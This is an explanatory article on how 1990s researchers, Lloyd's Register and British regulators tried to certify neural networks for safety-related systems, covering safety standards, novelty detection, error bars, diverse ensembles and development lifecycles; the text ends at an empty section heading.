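# Safety criteria and lifecycles for neural networks before deep learning

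## What safety standards asked of software, and what a neural network was in the 1990s

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets so that the function fits a collection of examples. Engineers in the 1990s used these networks for tasks that are hard to specify exactly, such as predicting how an engine will respond or detecting a worn bearing from its vibration. Between about 1994 and 2007, researchers, most of them in Britain, asked whether networks could also be used in safety-related systems, those whose failure could contribute to harm to people. The assessment company Lloyd's Register and the Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator of safety at work, also examined the question. Their proposals ranged from monitors for unfamiliar inputs to a full safety lifecycle, an ordered set of safety activities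 attached to each stage of a system's development and use.

Engineers already had standards for safety-related software, but these were hard to apply to neural networks, mostly because they were designed for hand-written programs.

### How a developer justified ordinary software

The two standards that matter most here are IEC 1508 and Defence Standard 00-55. The International Electrotechnical Commission circulated IEC 1508 as a draft meant for every industry, and it later became IEC 61508. The British Ministry of Defence published 00-55 first as an interim issue, *The Procurement of Safety Critical Software in Defence Equipment* (1991), and then as *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (1997). 00-55 covered only software, while other standards covered the safety of the whole ship or aircraft.

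Both start from the hazard, a state of the system that could lead to an accident. Hardware often reaches such a state because a part wears out or breaks at random, and engineers can estimate how often that happens from records of similar parts. Software does not wear out, and Bishop and Bloomfield's *The SHIP Safety Case Approach* describes all software faults as design faults, mistakes that the program repeats whenever the conditions that trigger them recur. Brazendale's *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector* (1995) described how the draft IEC 1508 treated random hardware faults separately from systematic faults, which include software faults.

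To guard against systematic faults, developers documented the software's requirements, design, code and tests, and showed which item from the previous step each new item served. Suppose an aircraft's software must lower the undercarriage when the pilot selects "down". An assessor should be able to trace that requirement to a component in the design, then to particular lines of code, and then to the tests that exercise them. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, in *Software Safety Arguments*, wrote that a complete argument must demonstrate this traceability, and must also give evidence that the requirements cover every hazard to which the software can contribute and that the software meets those requirements.

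In its strictest form, the chain was mathematical. *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (King et al., 1999) describes a project under the interim issue of 00-55 whose developers wrote the specification in Z, a notation built on set theory, and the code in SPARK, a restricted form of the programming language Ada. They carried out about 150 proofs about the specification, filling 500 pages, and proved about 9,000 verification conditions, small theorems that must hold if the code does what its developers claim. Critics had called such formality unrealistic, and King et al. offered the project as evidence that it was feasible. Every one of the proofs needed a precise statement of what the program was for.

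### Safety integrity levels

How much of this effort a system needs depends on the risk. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each of which limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously. The limit is a rate per hour for a function that runs continuously, and a probability of failure each time it is needed for one that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown.

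| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, continuous operation | Probability of dangerous failure per demand |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

A rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour means one dangerous failure in about eleven years of continuous operation. At 10⁻⁸ per hour, the least demanding rate within SIL 4, the interval is over 11,000 years, and nobody can test a program for that long.

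For software, therefore, the standards recommend a set of techniques for each level, and the developer and assessor agree to treat the level as reached if the developer has applied them. Weaver and colleagues doubted this inference. They pointed out that the evidence gathered in the process does not necessarily show numerically that the software has reached its level, and that failure data from service are scarce, partly because companies keep them confidential and partly because it is hard to tell how much the software contributed to an accident.

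Their complaint depends on the distinction between process-based and product-based arguments, which recurs throughout the work on neural networks. A process-based argument bases a claim of safety on how developers built the system, including which methods they used, how competent they were and who reviewed the work. A product-based argument uses evidence about the finished system's behaviour. If the danger is that an output arrives too late, an analysis of the code's longest possible running time is product evidence. Records showing that the analysts were competent and that they analysed the delivered version are process evidence. Weaver and colleagues wanted both, but they wanted the safety argument to rest mainly on product evidence.

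### The safety case

A developer sets out such arguments in a safety case, a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, traced the spread of safety cases to accidents such as the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform and the Clapham rail crash. The operators in those cases had safety standards but had failed to show that they had thought about safety systematically. Regulators responded by requiring operators to argue that their systems were safe instead of ticking off prescribed rules. A safety case has to state the use because almost anything is dangerous in some setting, which Kelly illustrated by inviting readers to try arguing for the safety of a house brick.

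Kelly's other complaint was that real safety cases often ran to hundreds of pages of analysis with no visible argument connecting them. His remedy was Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing the argument as a diagram. Boxes hold goals, which are claims about the system. Parallelograms hold strategies for breaking a goal into smaller ones, rounded boxes hold the context in which a claim applies, and circles hold solutions, which are items of evidence. In Kelly's example, the top goal is that the control logic of an industrial press is free of faults. One strategy is to argue that the logic meets all its safety requirements, and the other is to argue that it is free of every software hazard the engineers have identified. The second strategy leads to the claim that the press can close unintentionally after its point of no return only if a component fails. A fault tree and a set of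 test results directly support that claim. A reader who doubts the top goal can follow the diagram down to the box where the support looks weak.

The safety case comes from a standard sequence of activities. *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, in which the York computer scientists Kurd and Kelly first proposed criteria for networks, gives the order as follows, with the undercarriage again as the example.

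1. **Preliminary hazard identification.** Engineers list the states that could lead to an accident. One is an aircraft about to touch down with its wheels up.
2. **Functional hazard analysis.** They take each function in turn, ask what follows if it is absent, late or wrong, and, with a risk analysis, judge how severe and how probable the resulting accidents are.
3. **Preliminary system safety assessment.** They check the proposed design against the safety requirements and refine both, perhaps adding a manual release that does not depend on the software.
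4. **System safety analysis.** With the design and implementation complete, they show that the requirements hold, working backwards from each hazard to its possible causes and forwards from each possible fault to its effects.
5. **Safety case.** They assemble the argument and evidence, a task that runs alongside the other four.

For the second and fourth steps, an engineer must be able to say what each part of the system does and how it might go wrong.

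### The networks of the time

*Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems* (Paven, 1996), a master's thesis at Aston University for Lloyd's Register, illustrates what people then meant by a neural network. Its list of applications includes a Sharp microwave oven, an instrument that recognised sleep states from brain recordings, and the control of a blast furnace at Kobe Steel. Most industrial applications used one of two designs.

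The first is the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a network of layers of units, each of which applies a fixed non-linear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. With one hidden layer and one output, the formulas are

zⱼ = g(Σᵢ wⱼᵢ xᵢ + bⱼ)

y = Σⱼ vⱼ zⱼ + d

Here xᵢ are the inputs, zⱼ the values of the hidden units, and y the output; w, b, v and d are the weights (b and d, which multiply no input, are often called biases). A common choice for g is the logistic function, g(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The output formula above is suited to predicting a quantity. To classify inputs, designers added a function that turned the outputs into probabilities.

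Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units, and feed it x = (1.0, 0.5). Let the first hidden unit have weights 0.8 and −0.4 and bias 0.1. Its weighted sum is 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7, and g(0.7) = 0.668. The second has weights −0.5 and 1.2 and no bias, so its sum is −0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1, and g(0.1) = 0.525. With output weights 1.5 and −0.8 and output bias 0.2, the result is

y = 1.5 × 0.668 − 0.8 × 0.525 + 0.2 = 0.782

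That is the whole computation, called a forward pass, and a larger network only does more of it. It always takes the same small number of steps and has no loops that might fail to finish, which appeals to anyone who must guarantee a response time.

The second design, the radial basis function (RBF) network, has hidden units that respond according to the distance between the input and a stored centre:

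y = Σⱼ vⱼ φⱼ(‖x − cⱼ‖), usually with φⱼ(r) = exp(−r²/2sⱼ²)

Each centre cⱼ is a point in the input space, and the width sⱼ sets how quickly the unit's response falls with distance from that point. A unit with its centre at (1, 1) and a width of 0.5 gives 0.607 for the input (1.0, 0.5). For (5, 5) it gives about 10⁻²⁸, which is effectively zero. Paven noted that a designer can treat near-zero responses from all the units as a warning that the input lies far from the training data. The small MLP gives no such warning, because its output for (5, 5) is 0.760, close to its output for (1.0, 0.5), whether or not the training data included anything similar. The disadvantage of the RBF network is that the number of centres needed to cover the space can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

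Given enough hidden units, either design can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. This theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

### Training and generalisation

Training starts from examples, each an input paired with the target output t that the network ought to give. The developer picks a measure of error, typically

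E = ½ Σ (y − t)²

summed over all the examples, and an algorithm then changes the weights to make E smaller. Suppose the target for the forward pass above was 1.0. The output fell short by 0.218. The slope of the error with respect to the first output weight is (y − t) × z₁ = −0.218 × 0.668 = −0.145, so raising that weight reduces the error. A step of one tenth of the slope takes it from 1.5 to 1.515 and the output from 0.782 to 0.792. Gradient descent does this for all the weights together, thousands of times over. For an RBF network the usual recipe is quicker: a clustering method places the centres, and a single matrix calculation then gives the output weights.

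An MLP's error has many local minima, which are points where no small change to the weights reduces it. A training algorithm that only moves towards lower error can stop at one of these, though a much lower minimum may exist elsewhere. In *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications*, Nabney, Paven and colleagues therefore advised training several times from different random starting weights. They also advised recording the random seeds, because nobody could repeat the result without them.

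The goal of training is generalisation, which means good performance on inputs that the developer did not use in training, rather than a low error on the training examples. Real measurements contain noise, and a network with many weights can fit every noisy point but vary widely between them, which is called overfitting. Developers estimate generalisation by holding back some of the data. As training proceeds, the error on the training data keeps falling, while the error on the held-back data typically falls for a while and then rises as the network begins to fit the noise. The estimate is only as good as the held-back data. If they contain no example of an engine starting at −20 °C, a good score gives no information about cold starts.

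These networks were tiny by present standards. Paven told readers to expect more than 20 weights, and cautioned that this makes the error surface harder to picture than a two-dimensional drawing. One example in the thesis used four inputs to predict how long a fusion plasma holds its energy. An MLP with five hidden units for this task would have 31 weights, including biases. Kimi K2, a language model released by Moonshot AI in 2025, has about a trillion, some thirty billion times as many.

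Even in a network with only 31 weights, the code could not be traced back to requirements. Nabney and colleagues explained that engineers conventionally model a marine engine by working out the physics and programming the equations, whereas they train a network on measurements from a running engine. The network starts with no precise specification, and the data become in effect part of the program. The software that runs the network is short, is the same for every application, and can be assessed by ordinary means. But everything specific to the engine is in the weights, which Nabney and colleagues compared to the machine code that a compiler produces. The comparison is if anything too generous, because machine code has source code that an engineer can read. The weight of 1.5 in the worked example corresponds to no requirement, since it affects the output for every input and its meaning depends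 on the other eight numbers. Nabney and colleagues concluded that networks have to be assessed statistically, which they saw as a possible advantage because safety cases usually use probabilities of failure anyway. Statistical assessment is reasonable for a modest target, but demonstrating a demanding one by testing would take the same 11,000 years as before. Developers of ordinary software can fall back on analysing the design and code, but a network gives them only a list of numbers to analyse.

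## Recognising unfamiliar inputs and combining diverse networks, 1994 to 1997

The earliest proposals for making neural networks dependable added safeguards around the networks without changing their weights. Some researchers monitored the inputs, so that a system could stop relying on its network when they differed from the training data. Others trained several networks for the same task and combined their outputs, hoping that the networks would fail on different inputs.

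### Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, wrote that industry made limited use of networks partly because developers could not easily show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. He regarded novel inputs, those that differ significantly from the training data, as an important source of error. Such inputs can cause errors because training does not penalise bad outputs in regions without examples.

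Bishop proposed a quantitative procedure for assessing the novelty of inputs, and demonstrated it on the monitoring of pipelines that carry oil, water and gas together. *Analysis of Multiphase Flows Using Dual-energy Gamma Densitometry and Neural Networks* describes a monitoring task of this kind. An instrument passes gamma rays of two energies through the pipe along several lines, and networks use the readings to estimate how the three fluids are arranged and how much of each there is. The fluids can be arranged in many ways, so a network in service may well receive readings from an arrangement that was missing from its training data.

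A detector of this kind begins with the density of the training inputs, p(x), which is high where examples lie close together and low where they are rare. One common estimate places a small bell curve of width h on each of the N training inputs and averages them:

p(x) = (1/N) Σₙ exp(−(x − xₙ)²/2h²) / (h√(2π))

Suppose a network monitors an engine, and its training data contain coolant temperatures of 70, 72, 75 and 80 °C. With h = 5, the density is 0.062 per degree at 74 °C and 0.00023 at 95 °C. The designer sets a threshold, and the system flags any input whose density falls below it. The system can then discard the network's output, switch to a simpler controller or alert an operator.

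One way to choose the threshold, which is the difficult part, is to treat "novel" as a second class of input and ask which class is more probable. If novel temperatures are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 120 °C, their density is 1/120, or 0.0083. If novel and familiar inputs are equally common, the threshold is also 0.0083, and the system flags 95 °C. But if only one input in a hundred is novel, the threshold drops to 0.000084 and the system accepts the same reading. The training data cannot show which assumption is right, because by definition they contain no novel inputs. *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection* tried to reduce this guesswork in medical monitoring by building the density estimate gradually and reusing the threshold from that process in service. *Detecting Novel Classes with Applications to Fault Diagnosis* had also reported using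 density methods to reject unknown types of fault in a NASA task.

The density of the training data is a better guide than their range to whether an input is unfamiliar. If theRHS training readings cluster around 20 °C and around 80 °C, then 50 °C lies within the range, but no nearby data constrain the network's output there. Nabney and colleagues therefore defined interpolation as operating where the training data are dense, and extrapolation as operating where they are sparse. They recommended monitoring novelty in any safety-critical network.

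A density check cannot detect that a worn engine now responds differently to familiar inputs. It also needs far more data as the number of inputs grows. If each input is divided into ten intervals, two inputs give a hundred cells to fill, and ten inputs give ten billion.

### Error bars from uncertain weights

A density estimate shows that an input is unusual, but not how far wrong the output might be. Bishop had conjectured that the two were related, and he investigated this with Williams, Qazaz and another colleague at Aston University in *On the Relationship Between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density* (1995). The paper starts from the fact that many sets of weights fit the same examples about equally well. These sets give similar outputs near the examples but may give very different ones elsewhere. A Bayesian method therefore keeps a probability distribution over the weights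 instead of a single set. The distribution starts as a prior, which expresses what the designer considers plausible before collecting data, and each example narrows it.

The variance of a prediction then has two parts:

σ²(x) = g(x)ᵀ A⁻¹ g(x) + σν²

The last term is the variance of the noise in the measurements. In the first term, g(x) lists how much the output at x would change with a small change in each weight, and the matrix A records how tightly the prior and the data constrain the weights. The square root of the total is the error bar. For a network whose hidden units stay fixed during training, such as an RBF network with fixed centres, the formula for the first term is exact, and the matrix is

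A = A₀ + (1/σν²) Σₙ g(xₙ) g(xₙ)ᵀ

where A₀ comes from the prior. For an MLP it is an approximation.

The sum in A explains why error bars widen where data are sparse. Each example constrains the combination of weights that determines the output at that example. Outputs at nearby inputs depend on almost the same combination, so their variance falls too. Outputs at distant inputs depend on combinations that no example has constrained, so their variance stays close to the prior value.

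Suppose there is one input variable and a single training example. The prior variance of the output is 1 everywhere, the noise variance is 0.01, and the prior covariance between the outputs at two points a distance d apart is exp(−d²/2). At a distance d from the training example, the variance due to the weights is then 1 − exp(−d²)/1.01.

| Distance from the example | Variance due to the weights | Total variance | Error bar (one standard deviation) |
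|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.020 | ±0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.229 | 0.239 | ±0.49 |
| 1 | 0.636 | 0.646 | ±0.80 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.992 | ±1.00 |

A hundred examples at the same point instead of one would cut the variance due to the weights from 0.01 to 0.0001, but the error bar would shrink only from ±0.14 to ±0.10 because the noise remains.

Williams and colleagues also showed that, where data are plentiful, the variance due to the weights is roughly inversely proportional to data density. They tested this with inputs drawn from two overlapping clusters. Three models with 16 fixed hidden units each, trained on 1,000 examples, followed the predicted pattern closely, as did a small MLP with two hidden units and 200 examples. But they noted that the rule is reliable only at high density, where noise accounts for nearly all of the error bar anyway. In sparse regions, which matter most for safety,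 the error bars still tend to widen, but the rule no longer predicts by how much.

They identified another weakness in the table's first row. One isolated example can shrink the error bar almost to the noise level, and the usual method assumes that the noise is the same everywhere. If the method estimates very little noise from a thousand accurate measurements at low engine speed, a single measurement at high speed will produce a narrow error bar there too. Bishop and Qazaz later developed a method that lets the estimated noise vary with the input. The formula also leaves out any error caused by using the wrong kind of model for the data.

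RBF networks have a further problem, which is that their error bars can be narrow where they have no data. With fixed centres, g(x) is the list of hidden-unit responses. Far from every centre, these responses are almost zero, and so is the variance due to the weights. No sensible prior can compensate for a response as small as the 10⁻²⁸ in the earlier example, even if the designer chooses it by the covariance it implies between outputs, as Williams and colleagues advised. A designer using such a network needs a density check as well as error bars. Error bars can also be disappointing in practice, as they were in a commercial sleep monitor that Nabney and colleagues assessed.

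### Why several networks might fail less often

Software engineers had already tried another way to improve reliability, called N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs for the same task and the system takes a majority vote. Sharkey and Sharkey (1997), in *Combining diverse neural nets*, noted that a draft international standard listed the technique and that the Health and Safety Executive's guidelines recommended diversity and redundancy. But N-version programming was expensive, and Knight and Leveson had found in a 1986 experiment that separate teams tended to make similar mistakes.

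Neural networks reduced the cost of producing additional versions, because training another network takes computer time but very little human effort. Partridge and Sharkey (1994), in *Neural computing for software reliability*, studied the feasibility of using differently trained MLPs as the versions. Madahar and Ashmore (2019), in *Rethinking Diversity in the Context of Autonomous Systems*, still gave cheaper diverse software as an advantage of machine learning.

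Whether voting helps depends on how often the networks fail together. Suppose three networks each fail on 5% of inputs. If their failures are independent, the probability that at least two fail is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

or 0.725%, about a seventh of the original rate. Now suppose that 2% of inputs defeat all three networks, perhaps because the training data contain nothing like them. The majority then fails on at least 2% of inputs. If the remaining failures are independent, the total is about 2.3%, three times the figure for full independence. Two more networks would reduce 0.725% to 0.12% in the independent case, but they would do nothing for the shared 2% if those inputs defeated them too. Voting can even make matters worse. If every failure involves exactly two of the three networks, the majority fails on 7.5% of inputs.

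*Mitigating potential deviations*, a later guide from the University of York, likewise states that the value of layers of defence in autonomous vehicles depends crucially on the correlation between their failures.

Partridge and his colleagues at Exeter measured this with a quantity called coincident-failure diversity. For N networks, let fₙ be the share of failed test inputs that defeat exactly n of them, counting only inputs that defeat at least one. Then

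CFD = Σₙ fₙ (N − n)/(N − 1)

The value is 1 if no two networks fail on the same input and 0 if they always fail together. In the three-network example, it is 0.97 with independent failures and 0.80 with the shared 2%. Because 0.80 sounds high despite the shared failures, the measure needs to be read alongside the combined system's failure rate.

Sharkey and Sharkey used four levels instead. At Level 1, no test input makes more than one network fail. At Level 2, some inputs make several networks fail, but the majority is always right. At Level 3, the majority is sometimes wrong, but at least one network is always right, so a more elaborate method of combining the outputs might recover the correct answer. At Level 4, some inputs make every network fail, as the shared 2% does, so no method of combining the outputs can be fully reliable.

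### What to vary, and what the tests found

To make networks diverse, a developer can vary the starting weights, the number of hidden units, the training algorithm or the data. Sharkey and Sharkey argued for varying the data, since the data determine which function a network learns. They drew their evidence from a simulation of a ship's diesel engine. Networks had to distinguish normal combustion from fuel injected too early or too late, using the pressure in the cylinder, its temperature, or both. The researchers trained 243 networks, from nine training sets and nine sets of starting weights for each kind of input, and tested them on 314 examples.

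They then calculated the correlation between the networks' failures, where 1 means that the networks fail on the same inputs and 0 means no linear relationship. Networks that differed only in their starting weights had correlations above 0.9. Networks trained on separate sets of pressure data had correlations between 0.17 and 0.90. The correlation between a network trained on pressure and one trained on temperature was usually close to zero, though it reached 0.40 for one pair. Networks trained on both measurements had correlations of up to 0.77 with those trained on temperature alone, which is unsurprising because both used temperature.

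The finding about starting weights may not hold for other tasks. The Sheffield comparison covered an easy task on which most networks made few errors, and a harder task leaves more room for them to differ. Partridge (1996), in *Network Generalization Differences Quantified*, systematically studied the long-standing observation that small changes in conditions before training can produce networks that generalise very differently.

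When only one kind of measurement was available, the Sheffield group created diversity by distorting the data. Sharkey, Sharkey and Chandroth (1995), in *Neural Nets and Diversity*, had already recommended this alongside the use of two sensors. In the engine study, one network received the original pressure data and got 99.3% of the test examples right. Another received the same data passed through the hidden layer of a network trained to reproduce its own input, and scored 98.1%. A third received data scrambled by an untrained network with random weights, and scored 95.7%. No two of these networks got the same test example wrong, so a majority vote was right every time. A combination of networks trained on different measurements also scored 100%.

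These perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers had chosen these networks because they shared no failures on the 314 examples, so only the second set, of 100 examples, was an independent test. Single networks trained on pressure data failed on 1.67% of inputs on average, and a network with that failure rate would pass all of 100 random tests nearly one time in five. Even a system that failed on 3% of inputs would pass all 100 about one time in twenty. Sharkey and Sharkey acknowledged that any estimate of diversity depends on the test set.

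Partridge and Yates used more data and a harder task. In *Engineering reliable neural networks* (1995), they claimed that they could confidently undertake to improve on any single network. Their method, which they developed in *Engineering Multiversion Neural-Net Systems* (1996), was to train more networks than they needed and then choose a subset that worked well together. Partridge and Yates (1997), in *Data-Defined Problems and Multiversion Neural-Net Systems*, applied it to 20,000 distorted images of printed letters, each reduced to 16 numbers. They trained more than 130 MLPs and RBF networks with varied starting conditions and used 16,000 of the images to select three groups of nine. Each group maximised a different measure of diversity. The other 4,000 images gave these error rates:

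| Method | Error rate across the three groups |
|---|---|
| Best single network | 11.4% |
| More than half of the networks must be right | 14.1% to 18.4% |
| Most common answer wins | 8.9% to 10.6% |
| Average of the raw outputs | 6.5% to 7.2% |
| Weighted average | 5.4% to 5.9% |

The simple majority vote did worse than the best single network, although coincident-failure diversity on the test images was between 0.71 and 0.81. Partridge and Yates blamed weak networks, some of which recognised only about a third of the letters. Taking the most common answer worked better because wrong networks often chose different wrong letters, which split their votes. That advantage disappears in a system that only decides whether to raise an alarm, because each input has only one possible wrong answer.

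The weighted average roughly halved the error of the best single network, but a safety function that failed on 5.4% of demands would qualify only for SIL 1. Results at this level are also weak evidence about much rarer failures, where the remaining errors may be the ones that all the networks share. Salako and Strigini (2013) described the experimental evidence on software diversity as limited and hard to extend to highly reliable systems.

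### The objection that nobody knows what the networks compute

Kurd and Kelly accepted that diverse networks improved test results, but objected that nobody could analyse the function each network computed. They made much the same objection to error bars, which may help with uncertain outputs but leave the network a black box. If a safety case must show that the engine monitor never misses late injection at full load, a low overall error rate does not support that claim, because the few remaining errors might all occur at full load. An engineer also cannot tell from a vote among three unexplained networks which conditions to worry about.

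A defender could test full load separately and count missed faults apart from false alarms. This works for hazards that engineers have already identified, but it doesn't help them discover new ones. Partridge and Yates had a more fundamental reply. Developers use networks for problems such as recognising faces, where they have plenty of examples but little understanding of how the output depends on the input. They suggested that looking for parts of the network that match human concepts might be rather pointless, because people lack a good set of concepts for the problem. This lack of understanding is a good reason to use a network, but it also means that the usual analysis is unavailable, as Kurd and Kelly argued.

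The best defence combines the two safeguards with statistical testing. A novelty monitor restricts the network to inputs like those in the test data, and the tests put an upper bound on how often the combined system fails on such inputs. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of demands end in failure, the threshold for SIL 2, a developer needs about 300 representative tests without a failure. SIL 4 requires about 30,000, which is large but possible for a function that acts only on demand. The argument depends on the tests being representative, on the monitor drawing the boundary in the right place, and on the system having a safe response when it rejects an input. Kurd and Kelly would still have required analysis as well as testing for the most critical uses. Sharkey and Sharkey themselves proposed a subsidiary role for networks, such as monitoring fans, cooling systems and the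 quality of combustion.

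## Development rules and independent assessment, 1994 to 1999

A novelty monitor or a group of diverse networks makes a system safer only if its developers build and test it well. In the early 1990s engineers had no agreed rules for doing this, but over the next few years a government department and several researchers proposed some. Lloyd's Register wanted a way for an outside assessor to judge a network, and it commissioned Aston University to devise one.

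### Rules for developers and for a future standard

In 1994 the Department of Trade and Industry issued *Best Practice Guidelines for Neural Computing Applications*. The department was trying to interest British companies in the technology, and Tech Monitor reported that it was investing £5.75 million in a three-year programme of workshops, exhibitions, reference literature and clubs that would develop pilot applications. Nabney and colleagues later cited the guidelines' estimate that collecting and preparing data can take up to 40% of development time. Existing software standards barely covered that work.

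In *Safety critical neural networks*, Morgan and Austin (1995), of the University of York, complained that engineers had no "rigid" way to specify a network, by which they meant one that nobody could misinterpret. They saw two obstacles to proving that a network met such a specification, although a network's simplicity might suggest that the proof would be easier than for ordinary software. Engineers cope with a complicated program by dividing it into components and checking each one, but a network is difficult to divide into useful parts. People also tend to use networks on problems that have no well-defined formal solution, so existing verification methods were unlikely to work. Morgan and Austin concluded that developers might need more complete testing instead.

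A year later the same two researchers and Bedford listed what a certification standard for networks would have to contain. SCSC (2019), a guidance document from the Safety Critical Systems Club, reproduces the requirements one by one. Many concern development. The standard would have to specify:

- how developers obtain the high-level goals for the network, and how they ensure that the training data represent those goals;
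- which types of network they may use, and how they describe each type and its inputs and outputs unambiguously;
- how they describe the measure of performance that guides training;
- which development model they follow, and how much the managers and developers must know about neural networks;
- whether they use formal methods or rigorous argument for the software that implements the network.

The verification team would then test whether the network had learned the principles implicit in its training data, and investigate its behaviour over the whole input space. Even a single test in each of the ten billion cells of the earlier ten-input example would take nearly four months at a thousand tests a second.

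The remaining requirements concern hazards. Developers would have to establish how the network could fail and what the consequences would be, and check that adding it did not undermine the safety assessment of the rest of the system. They would also have to build the network so that data were available for two standard analyses. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each component can fail and trace the effects. In a hazard and operability study, a committee works through a design with guide words such as "more", "less" or "late" and asks what would follow from each deviation. It is hard to see how a committee could apply "more" to one weight of an ordinary MLP, since nobody can say what that weight is for. The list included the need for such data but no design that would provide them.

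Jackson and McDermid published *Certification of Neural Networks* in 1997, and Rodvold proposed a software development process for networks in critical applications in 1999. Kurd and Kelly cited Rodvold's process as an example of a lifecycle with no provision for hazard analysis.

### What Lloyd's Register needed

Lloyd's Register had offered certification since 1760, and by the 1990s it assessed software as well as ships. Paven, whose master's thesis was the first product of the joint project, gave the company's commercial reasons for the work. Neural networks were moving into safety-related products, with pilot studies under way on naval vessels and car ignition, and the first company able to assess them would have an advantage over its competitors. But if a system failed under the conditions for which Lloyd's Register had certified it, the company could lose its reputation and might be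 liable for the harm.

The project was to last three years. Its guidelines had to suit software assessors who were not specialists in neural networks and fit into an assessment that started with the whole system and worked down to its parts. The researchers limited themselves to MLPs and RBF networks that classify inputs or predict quantities. They estimated that these covered 70% to 80% of applications in process modelling, monitoring and control. They left out networks that keep learning after installation, networks with internal loops, and networks that directly control a machine. Leaving out controllers matters for safety because a controller's output changes its next inputs, so a small error can grow.

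### Training as compilation

Assessors needed a way to map a network onto ordinary software so they could decide which of their existing methods still applied, and comparing weights with machine code helped them do this. Nabney and colleagues likened the program that trains a network to a compiler, which translates source code into machine code. The data then correspond to source code, so developers must control versions of the data as strictly as other project documents.

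Nabney and colleagues expected the training program to be easier to certify than a real compiler, since neural network software is comparatively small. But certifying it achieves less, because a correct training program may still stop at a poor local minimum or fit the noise, whereas a correct compiler guarantees that the machine code does what the source code specifies. Certification rules out programming mistakes in the training program but doesn't show whether a particular set of weights is any good. The Aston guidelines therefore concentrate on the data, the training and the tests.

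### A lifecycle with six stages

Nabney and colleagues thought most of the development process would be familiar to software engineers. They said it could not be identical to ordinary software development because developers cannot write a precise functional specification at the start, the use of data creates extra tasks, and development has to be iterative. Their lifecycle has six stages, which for a model of a marine engine would run roughly as follows.

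1. Problem definition. The developers state what the model is for and how they will measure success, perhaps as the largest acceptable error in predicted exhaust temperature.
2. Data collection. They take measurements from the engine. They also record the costs of different errors and any prior knowledge, such as the fact that temperature varies smoothly with load.
3. Preliminary data analysis. They plot the data, deal with missing or corrupt readings, and decide which features to give the network.
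4. Model development. They train a range of models, starting with simple ones as benchmarks.
5. Integration. They connect the chosen model to the other software.
6. Operation and maintenance. They keep checking the model in service and retrain it when necessary.

At several points the developers may need more data and return to an earlier stage. Paven's earlier version had a seventh stage, before integration, for checking the models against the specification and testing their assumptions. The later version has no separate stage for this, although the guidelines still require the checks.

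Nabney and colleagues said that other published lifecycles often omitted two of these activities, collecting prior knowledge and validating the network during operation. Prior knowledge can constrain a network where data are scarce, and the novelty monitors and error bars of the time had made validation during operation more practical.

An assessor using the guidelines had to check that the developers had worked in a controlled and planned way, and that the finished network had passed its tests and met its specification. Nabney and colleagues held that neither check was sufficient alone. This gave evidence about the finished product more weight than was usual at Lloyd's Register, where, according to Paven, the quality criteria were mainly about process. Each check can catch problems that the other misses. If a developer accidentally puts some test examples into the training data, the test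 score will look excellent, and only the records of how the developer split the data will reveal the mistake. Testing is needed too, because a team can follow every rule and still produce a network that is wrong a fifth of the time.

The guidelines generally did not require specific techniques. Nabney and colleagues pointed to motor industry guidelines that took the same approach to checking whether a controller is stable. They also answered a likely complaint, that so much of the advice consisted of rules of thumb. They noted that a conventional controller relies on an approximate model of the machine, so engineers leave a wide margin before the point where theory predicts instability, and that margin is also a rule of thumb.

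### The sleep monitor

The researchers tried the guidelines on two real projects, with software assessors from Lloyd's Register taking part. One was Questar, a product already on the market that Oxford University had developed with Oxford Instruments. It read the electrical activity of a sleeping patient's brain and tracked how awake the patient was, second by second, to help clinicians diagnose sleep disorders. An expert needed about an hour to mark up one night's recording by hand in 30-second steps, while Questar took ten seconds. Its RBF network assigned each piece of the recording to one of three classes, and the software converted the result to a score between −1 and 1.

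The assessors praised much of the development work. The developers had used 30 years of clinical experience to choose the network's inputs, searched systematically for the best network size, and written scripts that made every experiment repeatable. They had compared the RBF network with linear models and found it significantly better. They had tested it on 7,200 samples against experts' markings and under clinical conditions. Questar's analysis matched an expert's about as well as a second expert's did.

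But the developers had set their performance targets only at the end of the project, when they already knew how well the network performed. They had not defined who would use the instrument or for what purpose. They also had not asked clinicians how much worse one kind of mistake was than another, which they needed to know to decide where the boundary between two classes should lie.

The more serious findings concerned unfamiliar data. The developers had constructed error bars, but these did not generalise well to new recordings. The network also tended to classify novel data as wakefulness, and the operational system had no monitor to detect such data. An RBF network gives almost the same output for any input far from all its centres, which may be why unfamiliar recordings ended up in one class. The developers also did not know how a different type of recorder would affect the results. A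 clinician using an unfamiliar recorder could therefore get results that wrongly showed a patient awake all night, with no warning that they were unreliable.

The test results would not necessarily have shown any of this. If all 7,200 samples came from familiar equipment, the network could have passed every test without showing how it would perform on an unfamiliar recorder. The assessors noticed the problem because they asked where the data came from.

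### The engine management prototype

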